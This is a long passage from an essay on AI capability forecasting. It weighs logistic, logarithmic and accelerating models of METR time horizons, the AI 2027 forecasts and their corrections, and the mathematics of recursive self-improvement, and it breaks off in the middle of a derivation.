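METR objects to logistic fits because small differences in early data can produce "wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings. For example, suppose an exponential and two logistic curves, with ceilings of 100 and 1,000 hours, all start at one hour with the same underlying growth rate. When the exponential reaches 8 hours, the logistic curves are at 7.5 and 7.9. Time horizon measurements are nowhere near precise enough to distinguish these values. After the exponential doubles seven more times, it is at 1,024 hours, while the logistic curves are at 91 and 506.

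A logistic curve with a distant ceiling is nearly the same as an exponential over the period measured so far, so it must fit nearly as well. METR therefore goes too far when it also calls the logistic curve a poor fit. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* found that a saturating curve fit as well as the three other curves it was compared with. METR's point about asymptotes is stronger, and it undermines any claim to have found a ceiling, including the claim that growth reached a turning point on 6 June 2025.

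Forecasters in other fields have often predicted too early that a trend would level off. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* cites annual solar power forecasts, which repeatedly showed new installations levelling off while actual installations kept growing. United Nations demographers likewise kept expecting falling birth rates to flatten. The essay puts Ge and colleagues' forecast at the top of its list because the next model released after their analysis did not fit their curve. These failures are hand-picked, so they don't show how often such forecasts are right, but they do show that correctly believing growth must end someday does little to help forecasters predict when.

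Astral Codex Ten proposes Lindy's law as a default for trends that nobody understands, which means expecting a trend to continue for about as long as it has already lasted. In its version, a trend that has run for T years has a T/(T + s) chance of running for at least s more. Counting from 2019 to 2026 gives T = 7 and a 22% chance that the trend changes within two years. But the result depends on the starting date. If the relevant trend is the faster one that began in 2024, then T = 2 and the chance is 50%. The change could just as well be an acceleration as a slowdown.

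### What a plateau would require

Leaving aside the dates, Ge and colleagues argue that progress will flatten unless someone finds another improvement on the scale of reasoning. They say explicitly that they built this into the model rather than discovering it in the data, and they leave the question of whether another breakthrough is coming to experts in the field.

The history of airspeed records, another of Astral Codex Ten's examples, fits this version well. Engineers improved propeller aircraft until they approached the limits of the design, then switched to jets and improved those in the same way. An S-curve fitted to propeller aircraft might have predicted their top speed well but badly underestimated how fast later aircraft could go. The sequence ended when the last technology reached its limit at around 3,500 kilometres an hour and no government or company wanted a faster aircraft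 enough to pay for a new technology.

A forecaster who extends METR's exponential assumes that new techniques will keep arriving roughly on schedule, whereas a plateau forecast assumes that the next one won't. Past time horizons reflect how often breakthroughs came, so it is reasonable to expect more, but fitting a curve to them cannot guarantee another. Judging how likely another is requires evidence such as research budgets, the growth of data centres and the methods that laboratories have not yet exhausted.

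The case for levelling off would also be stronger with an explanation of what could limit the time horizon. Ge and colleagues cite work by Sinha and others showing that shrinking gains in single-step accuracy can produce exponential growth in the length of task an AI completes. If one mistake ruins a task and each step succeeds with probability p, an AI has an even chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 138 at 99.5% and 693 at 99.9%, so task length rises tenfold while accuracy levels off. Under this simple model, the horizon stops growing only if the error rate stops falling, for instance because current training cannot remove some share of mistakes.

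Growth might level off on work that a computer cannot check. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Newsroom America reports that one of METR's new tests asked models to design evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. This single result does not establish a plateau, because the models could be improving quickly from a low level. To find out, METR would have to give the same kind of task to several generations of models.

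## The view that growth slows but never stops

Growth can keep slowing without capability approaching a ceiling, if the yearly gains shrink slowly enough. The case for this curve comes mostly from arguments about diminishing returns, which people usually make to rebut predictions of explosive growth.

### A sum that grows slowly without limit

Suppose AI capability rises by 1 point in the first year, 1/2 point in the second, 1/3 point in the third, and so on, following the harmonic series. The total grows without limit, but it takes 83 years to pass 5 points and 12,367 years to pass 10.

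Even so, the total has no upper limit. The terms 1/3 and 1/4 add up to more than 1/2, and so do the next four terms, and the eight after those. Each later block, twice as long as the one before, also adds more than half a point, so the total eventually passes any number.

The blocks also show that the growth is logarithmic, because each lasts twice as long as the one before and adds about the same amount. After n years, the total is close to ln n + 0.577. Doubling the number of years adds about 0.69 points, and gaining one more point takes about 2.7 times as many years in total.

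Other patterns of gains behave very differently, even if they also start with one point in the first year.

| Yearly gains | Years to pass 5 points | Years to pass 10 points | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ... | 83 | 12,367 | None |
| Each 10% smaller than the last | 7 | Never | 10 points |
| Each 10% larger than the last | 5 | 8 | None |

Gains that grow by 10% a year produce exponential growth. If they instead shrink by 10% a year, they form a geometric series whose total approaches a ceiling. Harmonic gains (1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on) fall by half at first, but after a century they fall by only about 1% a year, and their total grows without limit. If both series start with the same gain, the one with a ceiling has the higher total from the second year until year 12,367, so fast early progress does not show that a limit is far away.

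### Ideas that get harder to find

Gains might shrink because researchers make the easy discoveries first. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back, so that the remaining fish are the hardest to catch. He cites Scannell and colleagues, who found that each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Rich countries raised spending on farming research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Bloom and colleagues estimated that research on computer chips became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014.

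Thorstad expects AI researchers to face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems themselves. He grants that AI could escape one cause of the decline, the growing body of knowledge that human researchers have to master.

Falling productivity doesn't by itself make growth logarithmic. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years despite the eighteenfold drop, because companies spent enough to make up for it. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use a standard economic model that allows for both effects:

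dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI algorithms, E is the computing power that developers spend on experiments, λ is the return to those experiments, and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. If E stays constant, A grows like t^(1/β), so its percentage growth rate falls towards zero, but A grows faster than a logarithm. If E grows exponentially, A eventually does too, at λ/β times E's growth rate.

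In a logarithmic model, the research needed for each further point of capability rises more steeply, with each point taking a fixed multiple of the research the last one took. If the first point takes one unit of research, the second two and the third four, then ten points take 1,023 units in total and twenty take about a million. Capability grows logarithmically over time if the amount of research done each year stays constant, and linearly if that amount grows exponentially.

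Thorstad cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling as evidence of diminishing returns. In all five, exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains in performance. He also notes that the number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, which he considers implausible. If intelligence instead grew with the logarithm of hardware, it would have risen by 25 equal steps, one for each doubling in the number of transistors.

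The evidence from chess and Go is weaker than it looks, because Elo ratings are already logarithmic. A lead of 400 points corresponds to expected odds of ten to one, and a lead of 800 to a hundred to one. So when a program's rating rises steadily, its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially.

Returns are more plausibly logarithmic in weather prediction, because small measurement errors grow exponentially in a chaotic system. If the errors double every two days, halving the initial errors extends the forecast by only two days. An extra week requires measurements about eleven times as precise, and the week after that requires another elevenfold improvement.

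Some of Thorstad's other arguments point to a ceiling instead. If programmers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole can become at most ten times faster. Transistors are also approaching the size of atoms. Thorstad concludes that the advocates of explosive growth have not justified their assumptions, but he does not forecast logarithmic growth in particular.

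### Capability as a logarithm of compute and data

A more direct argument for a logarithm starts from the item response model. If ability in that model is the logarithm of effective compute, a benchmark should go from 10% to 90% over a fixed multiple of effective compute. A harder but equally steep benchmark should need the same multiple, starting from a higher level. If effective compute grows at a steady rate, both should take about the same time to saturate. Many benchmarks do saturate within a couple of years, but this may be partly because researchers have little reason to publish a test that current models already pass and often avoid tests that models would fail for years.

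Computing power is also of little use without enough training data. Under a common rule for balancing the two, ten times as much computing power calls for about three times as much data. Each equal step in ability then requires adding more data than the last. Outside mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers to AI-generated problems, getting more data often means running more experiments, which may be slow or expensive.

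The AI researcher François Chollet, who specialises in measuring AI capabilities, makes a related argument, which the economics blog Noahpinion discusses at length. He describes intelligence as how efficiently a mind turns information into skill, and says that improving it is like "making the ball rounder". Once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere, further improvement barely matters. This is really an argument for a ceiling, at least on intelligence as he defines it. He expects machines to have other advantages, such as speed and perfect memory, but thinks people can get much of the same benefit from external tools.

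### What reinvested returns add up to

If AI does AI research, its current capability affects how fast it improves. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asks what an AI would gain by repeatedly using its improvements to make further improvements. He compares the process to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron leads to fewer than one more on average and grows exponentially if it leads to more than one.

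In what he calls the "intelligence fizzle", an AI that puts an amount of work w into improving itself gets back only log(w). Reinvesting that return gives log(w + log(w)), then log(w + log(w + log(w))), and so on. With w = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the results are 6.908, 6.915 and 6.915, so the sequence settles almost at once.

That calculation adds only the latest return to the original work. If the AI can build on all its earlier work, the total W grows by log(W) in each round. Starting from 1,000, it reaches about 1,720 after 100 rounds and 106,000 after 10,000. The AI's output per round rises from 6.9 to 7.5 and then to 11.6. Output never stops rising, but each further gain takes many more rounds, so reinvestment produces slow but unbounded growth, not an explosion.

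The result depends on treating the AI's research speed as equal to its logarithmic score. If each extra point instead multiplied its speed by a constant, the total work could grow exponentially and the score would rise steadily. The philosopher David Chalmers defends a similarly optimistic assumption, that more intelligent designers can always design proportionately more intelligent systems. His example is the difference between Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, and an average person. Thorstad replies that a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, cannot show that returns won't diminish over many rounds.

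Yudkowsky argues that growth would not fizzle out. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so large gains in intelligence did not require exponentially more effort. He admits that the comparison is greatly oversimplified. It also concerns evolved brains, and the effort needed to improve software could grow quite differently.

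### How slower compute growth delays milestones

Suppose that capability is the logarithm of an input. If the input grows by a factor G in a year, capability rises by ln G:

capability = ln(input), so progress per year = ln G

*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, which Epoch AI published in October 2026, gives two values of G. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If chip sales were the input, progress would have slowed from 1.79 to 0.92 points a year. A milestone that was five years away at the old pace would be almost ten years away at the new one, even though companies were buying far more chips.

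These rates measure chip sales rather than training runs. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or 1.61 points a year. Leading companies have been acquiring computing power faster than the industry as a whole. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. These companies can't outpace chip production indefinitely, because they would eventually be using most of the world's AI chips.

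Better algorithms would also reduce the slowdown. If they multiplied the effectiveness of computing power by 3.5 each year, the pace would fall from ln(6 × 3.5) = 3.04 to ln(2.5 × 3.5) = 2.17, a drop of 29% instead of nearly half. But this calculation assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same rate when computing power grows more slowly.

Whitfill and colleagues assume that algorithmic progress depends on computing power, because developers need it for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. They infer that METR's time horizon is a power of effective compute, since both the horizon and computing power grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025. Halving the growth rate of computing power therefore also halves the growth rate of the horizon. If the model also includes the work of human researchers, whose numbers might keep growing, the horizon's growth rate falls by about 45% instead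 of 50%.

To check the power law, the researchers compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the algorithms stay nearly the same. Over about four orders of magnitude of training compute, the horizon roughly followed a power law, growing by a factor of about 2.8 for each tenfold increase in compute. The evidence covers only two families, and the researchers inferred many of the horizons from benchmark scores. The largest models also fell somewhat below this trend, though less so after a correction for how efficiently developers had trained them.

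Whitfill and colleagues then applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, under which its computing power grows at close to the historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. A one-month horizon at 50% success arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 under the simple trend. At 80% success, the delay is seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period.

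The researchers also tried a version in which the returns to computing power gradually decline. It fits the two model families slightly better, and it delays a one-week horizon by seven years instead of two. The reported horizon of about a working week in November 2026 is hard to reconcile with that version. That horizon is a weaker test of the main model, because OpenAI projects that growth in computing power won't slow until about 2028.

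Recent history counts against a simple link between chip sales and capability. METR's time horizons started doubling faster around 2024, just as growth in chip sales slowed. Reasoning models may explain this, since a technique that gets more capability from each chip can temporarily outweigh slower growth in the number of chips. Whitfill and colleagues also leave out the possibility that AI researchers improve algorithms quickly without much more computing power, and say their model would stop applying if that happened.

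### A panel with distant dates

Some forecasters expect the most demanding milestones to be decades away. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that asked when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The survey defined this as a commercially available system that does at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a 90th-percentile professional, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour.

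The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, gave a median of 2047. The panel did not say what curve it expected capability to follow, and its dates could fit several. Even under exponential growth, the last few occupations could take a long time if AI remained much weaker at them.

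The panel's near-term forecasts already look too slow. Experts expected the best 80% time horizon to be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, and superforecasters expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The median expert also expected the 80% horizon to reach eight hours in 2030. If the 80% horizon is still four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours has already reached an 80% horizon of roughly seven to ten hours.

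In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found the same tendency more widely. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, while experts underestimated it less. This is a reason to suspect that the panel's distant dates are too late, although errors over 18 months may not carry over to a forecast for 2050.

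### Logarithmic scores and exponential usefulness

The main objection to the slow-growth view is that a logarithmic score can describe the same progress as exponentially growing usefulness. Suppose a model has a one-hour horizon, and its developers increase computing power tenfold three times. At the rate found in the Llama and Qwen results, the horizon would grow to about 3, 8 and then 23 hours. A score that counts the tenfold increases would go from 0 to 1, 2 and then 3. The returns to computing power look poor on that score, even though each increase lets the AI take on work nearly three times as long.

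This also answers part of Thorstad's challenge. He invited defenders of rapid growth to name a plausible measure of intelligence that had consistently grown exponentially, and said that nobody had named one. METR published its time-horizon measure the following year. Thorstad could reply that a model with ten times the horizon isn't ten times as intelligent, but the choice of scale is a separate dispute. For forecasting what AI will be able to do, the length of the tasks it completes is often more informative than an intelligence score.

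Companies' spending suggests that they value these gains. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Spending this much would be hard to justify if a much larger computing budget made AI only slightly more useful, though investors may be expecting returns that never arrive.

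AI could also become much more useful even if individual AIs hardly became more intelligent. Noahpinion points out that companies can run more copies of an AI by building more data centres, but cannot manufacture more people. AI could also collect the many small tricks that skilled workers use but don't write down, or exploit patterns in nature that are too complex for any person to understand.

How much the extra copies help depends on the work. A thousand AIs can answer a thousand customers, so their output grows with their number. But in Yudkowsky's fizzle scenario, millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann accomplish only logarithmically more than one, because the remaining discoveries are so hard. The slow-growth view is most convincing for problems of this second sort, such as extending a weather forecast, where people care about the extra days and each one requires a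 multiple of the resources needed for the last.

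## The view that each doubling comes faster than the last

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, so the time between doublings shrinks. If returns diminish, each doubling should instead be harder. The group's best-known work, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a scenario in which AI takes over all coding at an invented company in March 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of the year.

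### Infinitely many doublings in forty months

Suppose the first doubling takes t₁ months and each later one takes d times as long as the one before. The first n doublings then take:

t₁(1 + d + d² + ... + dⁿ⁻¹) = t₁(1 − dⁿ)/(1 − d)

If each doubling takes d times as long as the one before, and d is below 1, the doubling times form a geometric series. Infinitely many doublings then fit into t₁/(1 − d) months, where t₁ is the length of the first doubling in months. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one is 10% shorter than the one before, the total is 4/0.1 = 40 months.

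| Months from start | Doublings every 4 months | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 (8 times the horizon) | 3.4 (10 times) |
| 24 | 6 (64 times) | 8.7 (415 times) |
| 36 | 9 (512 times) | 21.9 (3.8 million times) |
| 40 | 10 (1,024 times) | No limit |

Solving the series for the horizon gives the hyperbolic curve h = h₀/(1 − t/T)^k, where T is the end date and k = ln 2/(−ln d). With d = 0.9, k is about 6.6, which is high enough to keep the curve close to an exponential for the first year.

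The end date depends heavily on d. If the first doubling takes four months, the end date comes after 27 months when d is 0.85, 50 months when d is 0.92, and 80 months when d is 0.95.

### Why longer tasks might become easier to reach

An AI could have an infinite time horizon even if some problems were always too hard for it, because METR measures a task's length by how long a human expert takes, not by how difficult it is. Experts have no fixed limit on the length of task they can complete. An engineer who can finish a one-month project can often finish a one-year project, given a year. An AI that reliably did everything experts can do would have no task length at which its success rate fell to 50%, so its horizon would be infinite.

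METR's researchers made this point when they introduced the measure, and the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* builds on it. If AI reaches that level with a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially as effective compute increases.

People also fail at long tasks, so an AI that matched them would not necessarily succeed 80% of the time. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, responds by imagining human coders who work 100 times faster than normal and could therefore make 100 attempts in the time allowed for one. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success and the attempts were independent, there would be an 87% chance that at least one succeeded. The coders would also have to recognise the success. Independence is a strong assumption, because a team that lacks a necessary idea may fail all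 100 times for the same reason.

The infinite-horizon argument also doesn't show when doublings should start to come faster. The horizon could double steadily until AI nearly matched experts on tasks of every length, and only then shoot up. Lifland expects the acceleration to appear earlier, because long tasks depend on a shared set of skills. Someone working on a project for months has to repeatedly break it into parts, attempt each one, notice mistakes and revise the plan. Getting better at planning should therefore help with many long tasks at once. Short tasks depend more on specialised knowledge, which has to be learned subject by subject.

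Training could instead make later doublings slower, because with the same computing power, a model that learns from its own attempts can make far fewer attempts at month-long projects than at hour-long ones. The shared-skills argument makes shrinking doubling times plausible, but it doesn't supply a value for d.

To estimate d, Lifland judged how hard various increases in task length would be, without first working out what his answers implied. Comparing the step from one hour to four hours with the step from one week to four weeks gave a d of about 0.93. Comparing the step from one week to four weeks with the step from one year to four years gave about 0.7. A constant d is therefore only a rough approximation even of his own view. He expects substantial acceleration to begin somewhere between weeks and months, a range that the best models have only just reached.

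### titotal's criticism of the AI 2027 model

The timelines model behind *AI 2027* forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two versions extended METR's 80% time horizon to the length that the forecasters guessed a superhuman coder would need. It gave 45% weight to each doubling needing 10% less progress than the last, 10% to doublings getting harder, and the rest to steady growth. It also assumed that AI would speed up research, so growth accelerated even in the steady case.

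In June 2025 the physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique, arguing that the model had neither a strong theoretical basis nor a good fit to past data, and that people shouldn't base life decisions on it. The AI Futures Project conceded that its case for shrinking doublings had been underdeveloped, but decided that 45% had been too low. It also replied that people who reject such models still have to make decisions that depend on when advanced AI arrives, and would have only intuition to go on.

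titotal also noticed that the starting horizon had no effect on the date at which the curve reaches infinity. Someone could replace 15 minutes with 15 nanoseconds and get the same end date, because t₁/(1 − d) doesn't contain the horizon. The forecasters answered that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, since on their theory the difficulty of a doubling depends on how capable AI already is. That is a reasonable reply, but it means the curve also has to fit the past. If the latest doubling took four months, earlier ones must have taken longer, by a factor of 1/d each time.

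With d = 0.92, extrapolating back from o3 to GPT-2 gives a gap of 76 months, close to the actual 74. With d = 0.9, the gap is 87 months. But a constant doubling time of 207 days gives about 80 months, so the close match at d = 0.92 is little evidence that doubling times have been shrinking. The forecasters put more weight on their theoretical arguments than on the past data.

The most consequential error titotal found was in the code for AI's effect on research. In the model, AI made research 1.1 times as fast at the start and would make it 8.5 times as fast once a superhuman coder existed. For the halfway point, the code used the geometric mean of those figures, 3.06. Lifland had meant to take the geometric mean of only the amounts above 1, which are 0.1 and 7.5, and then add 1 back, which gives 1.87. titotal ran the faulty version backwards and found it implied that earlier AI had made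 research slower than having no AI at all. Fixing this error alone delayed the median date by nine months.

A graph on the *AI 2027* website caused a separate dispute because the model had not produced it. The forecasters had drawn a simplified curve in which each doubling was meant to take 15% less time than the last. They later found a mistake in the code for this curve too, which made the curve rise faster in 2025 than almost any run of the actual model. Kokotajlo and Alexander had publicly compared new METR results with this curve. The group later called those results minor evidence, mostly about the speed of doubling rather than whether it was accelerating.

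The group paid $500 each to titotal and to another critic, Peter Johnson. With Lifland's settings, the corrections, including a few of the group's own, together moved the simpler version's median date from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The corrections show that the original date deserved little confidence, but they don't refute the idea that each doubling comes faster than the last.

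Even before the corrections, few of the forecasters' own medians matched the scenario. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median for a superhuman coder was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that 2027 was close to Kokotajlo's median when the group started writing, but by publication it was only the most likely single year. The most likely year can come before the median if the forecast has a long tail of later dates.

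### From effective compute to a date

The group released a new model in December 2025. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts an Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a leading company's entire coding staff. It works in four steps:

1. It projects the company's computing power and research staff, and expects both to grow more slowly in future.
2. It calculates how fast software improves from experiments and from human and AI labour, allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Training compute and software efficiency together give effective compute.
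3. It converts effective compute into an 80% time horizon. If the first doubling takes a certain number of tenfold increases in effective compute, the second takes d times that number, the third d² times, and so on.
4. It records the date when the horizon reaches a length that the forecaster considers sufficient for an Automated Coder.

Running the calculation many times with different settings produces a range of dates. Lifland's median for d is 0.92, so the effort needed per doubling halves after about eight doublings. Because d applies to effective compute, doublings can take more calendar time if chip supplies grow slowly, and less if AI speeds up research.

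The forecasters are very unsure what horizon an Automated Coder needs. Kokotajlo asks whether a one-month horizon would be enough or whether it would have to be 100 years. The next table shows how much the required horizon matters in a simplified case, where effective compute grows steadily, the 80% horizon starts at one hour and the first doubling takes four months.

| Horizon required | Steady growth (d = 1) | d = 0.92 | d = 0.9 |
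|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 30 months | 23 months | 22 months |
| One working year | 44 months | 30 months | 27 months |
| 100 working years | 70 months | 38 months | 34 months |
| Infinite | Never | 50 months | 40 months |

Raising the required time horizon from a month to 100 years delays the forecast date by more than three years under steady growth, but by only 15 months if each doubling takes 92% as long as the last (d = 0.92). The required horizon therefore matters much less when doubling times shrink, but the forecast then depends on d, which nobody can measure well.

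The full model is also sensitive to d. With Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, steady growth (d = 1) delays the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. If he also assumes that the horizon keeps doubling at its recent pace of about every four months, the date becomes 2030. One user who set d to 1 in the public version got 2042, so the other settings matter too.

With Lifland's median settings and shrinking doubling times in both models, a superhuman coder arrives in December 2031 in the new model and January 2027 in the old one. The AI Futures Project attributes about two of the five extra years to a smaller effect of AI on research before coding is fully automated. Slower growth in computing power and staff adds about a year, and so does the need for computing power to run experiments. The remaining year comes from revised settings, mostly for the time horizon.

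### What happened in 2025 and 2026

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario with events up to the end of 2025. They estimated that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted, so changes that the scenario predicted would take 6.5 months took about ten. With more data in July 2026, they raised the estimate to about 75%.

| Measure | *AI 2027* prediction | Result |
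|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, compared with the model | Central path to a 2027 superhuman coder | 1.04 times the predicted pace |
| 80% time horizon, compared with the website graph | The faulty curve | 0.66 times the predicted pace |

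The coding benchmark was the clearest miss. Scores had started at 72%, so they rose by 2.5 points instead of 13.

The time horizon was on schedule against the central path, but a third too slow against the faulty curve that readers of *AI 2027* saw. The central path is the fairer test of the model, because the forecasters never meant to publish the faulty curve, but as a public prediction it was too fast.

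In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead put the overall pace at 70% to 90% of the scenario's. They judged its account of early 2026, which centred on AI automating coding, to be very accurate. Its account of mid-2026 was less accurate. As far as they knew, China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort, and leading American companies had not reached the predicted level of security. The scenario had put Chinese AI about six months behind the best American models, while an analysis using the ECI suggested about four months.

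Unlike most of the forecasts Todd checked, *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred. Its forecast was fairly close, but that doesn't confirm that each doubling comes faster than the last, because a fast exponential would also have come fairly close.

The time horizons of 2026 can't settle whether doublings are speeding up either. If the first doubling after Claude Opus 4.5 took four months, a steady exponential would reach 43 hours a year after the model's release, and a curve with d = 0.92 would reach 52. The reported horizon of about 40 hours, a working week, is slightly closer to steady growth, but the uncertainty is far larger than the difference between the two curves.

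In December 2025, Kokotajlo doubted that shrinking doubling times explained the faster trend since 2024. Progress on other benchmarks had also sped up, which the theory doesn't explain. He thought the rapid growth of reinforcement learning was a more likely cause, though he didn't rule out that the predicted acceleration had begun.

### The move to research speed-up and revenue

The forecasters' medians first moved later and then, during 2026, much earlier.

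| Forecast published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The November change is larger than it looks from the dates alone because the milestones differ. A superhuman coder is somewhat more capable than an Automated Coder, and a superhuman AI researcher can also replace the people who choose and interpret experiments.

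The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives several reasons for the change in April. METR had revised its task suite, and new models had continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one.

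By August, Lifland and colleagues had stopped relying mainly on the time horizon. They said that nobody knew which horizon corresponded to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one did, and that disagreements about d led to very different dates. They now gave the most weight to coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers.

The simplest version of this method assumes that the excess of the uplift over 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder around May 2028. If the current uplift were only 1.2, it would arrive about a year later.

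This method doesn't require each doubling to come faster than the last. Its weak point is that its measurement of uplift relies heavily on what employees say about their own work.

The third method uses revenue. The leading AI company's annualised revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI, so the forecasters extended that relationship and guessed how much a company with an Automated Coder would earn. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on profit margins and how much computing power a company reserves for customers.

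Kokotajlo felt somewhat more confident because all three methods gave him nearly the same date. He says he chose the settings before calculating the results. But he chose all of them himself, and the group acknowledges that its existing views could have influenced its choices.

### The November 2026 forecast

The largest change came three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these estimates, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

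On this measure, actual progress was now five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The forecast dates had moved two years later in the December 2025 model because it used a lower estimate of AI's early effect on research, and that estimate now appeared too low.

All the forecasters now expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

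In one method, they kept only the runs of the existing model that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up. The median date in those runs was February 2027. The dates were later when they also required the runs to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, because this implied slower growth than in most of the runs they had first kept.

If the observed speed-up had less than a 4% chance under the model, the runs that survive this filtering have unusual settings, and the true explanation may instead be something the model leaves out. Lifland and colleagues looked for reasons their model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

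Simpler methods gave somewhat later dates. A straight-line extension of the recent improvement in AI's ability to choose and interpret experiments put a superhuman AI researcher before the end of 2027. Extending employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. Neither method includes further acceleration from automation, so forecasting a superhuman AI researcher within two years no longer depends on each doubling coming faster than the last.

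Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's findings concern the automation of AI research and don't show that an AI researcher would quickly produce AI that beats experts in every other field, where collecting data may take much longer. He also thinks that more computing power for experiments probably explains part of Anthropic's acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees with the group about the direction but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He notes that small errors in the rate of acceleration can shift the forecast date by a lot.

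## The view that AI improving AI leads to explosive growth

An AI that can do AI research could help build a more capable successor, which could then do the same. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. The mathematician I. J. Good predicted in 1965 that it would produce an "intelligence explosion". *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for progress so fast that years of advances happen within months or less. Its co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, along with senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic.

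They focus on software because a company can use an improved model for research almost immediately, whereas better chips take years of construction and manufacturing. They calculate that if AI matched expert researchers and cost about as much to run as today's models, one leading company could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands these companies employ now. Whether progress would then explode depends on how much harder each further improvement becomes.

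### Growth that feeds on itself

The standard model is a differential equation, which gives the speed of growth at each moment:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is AI capability, dA/dt is how fast it is rising, and k is a positive constant. The exponent r sets how strongly current capability speeds up further improvement, so doubling A multiplies dA/dt by 2^r. As A rises, the percentage growth rate, kA^(r−1), falls if r is below 1, stays constant if r equals 1, and rises if r is above 1.

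Dividing both sides by A^r and integrating gives, for any r except 1:

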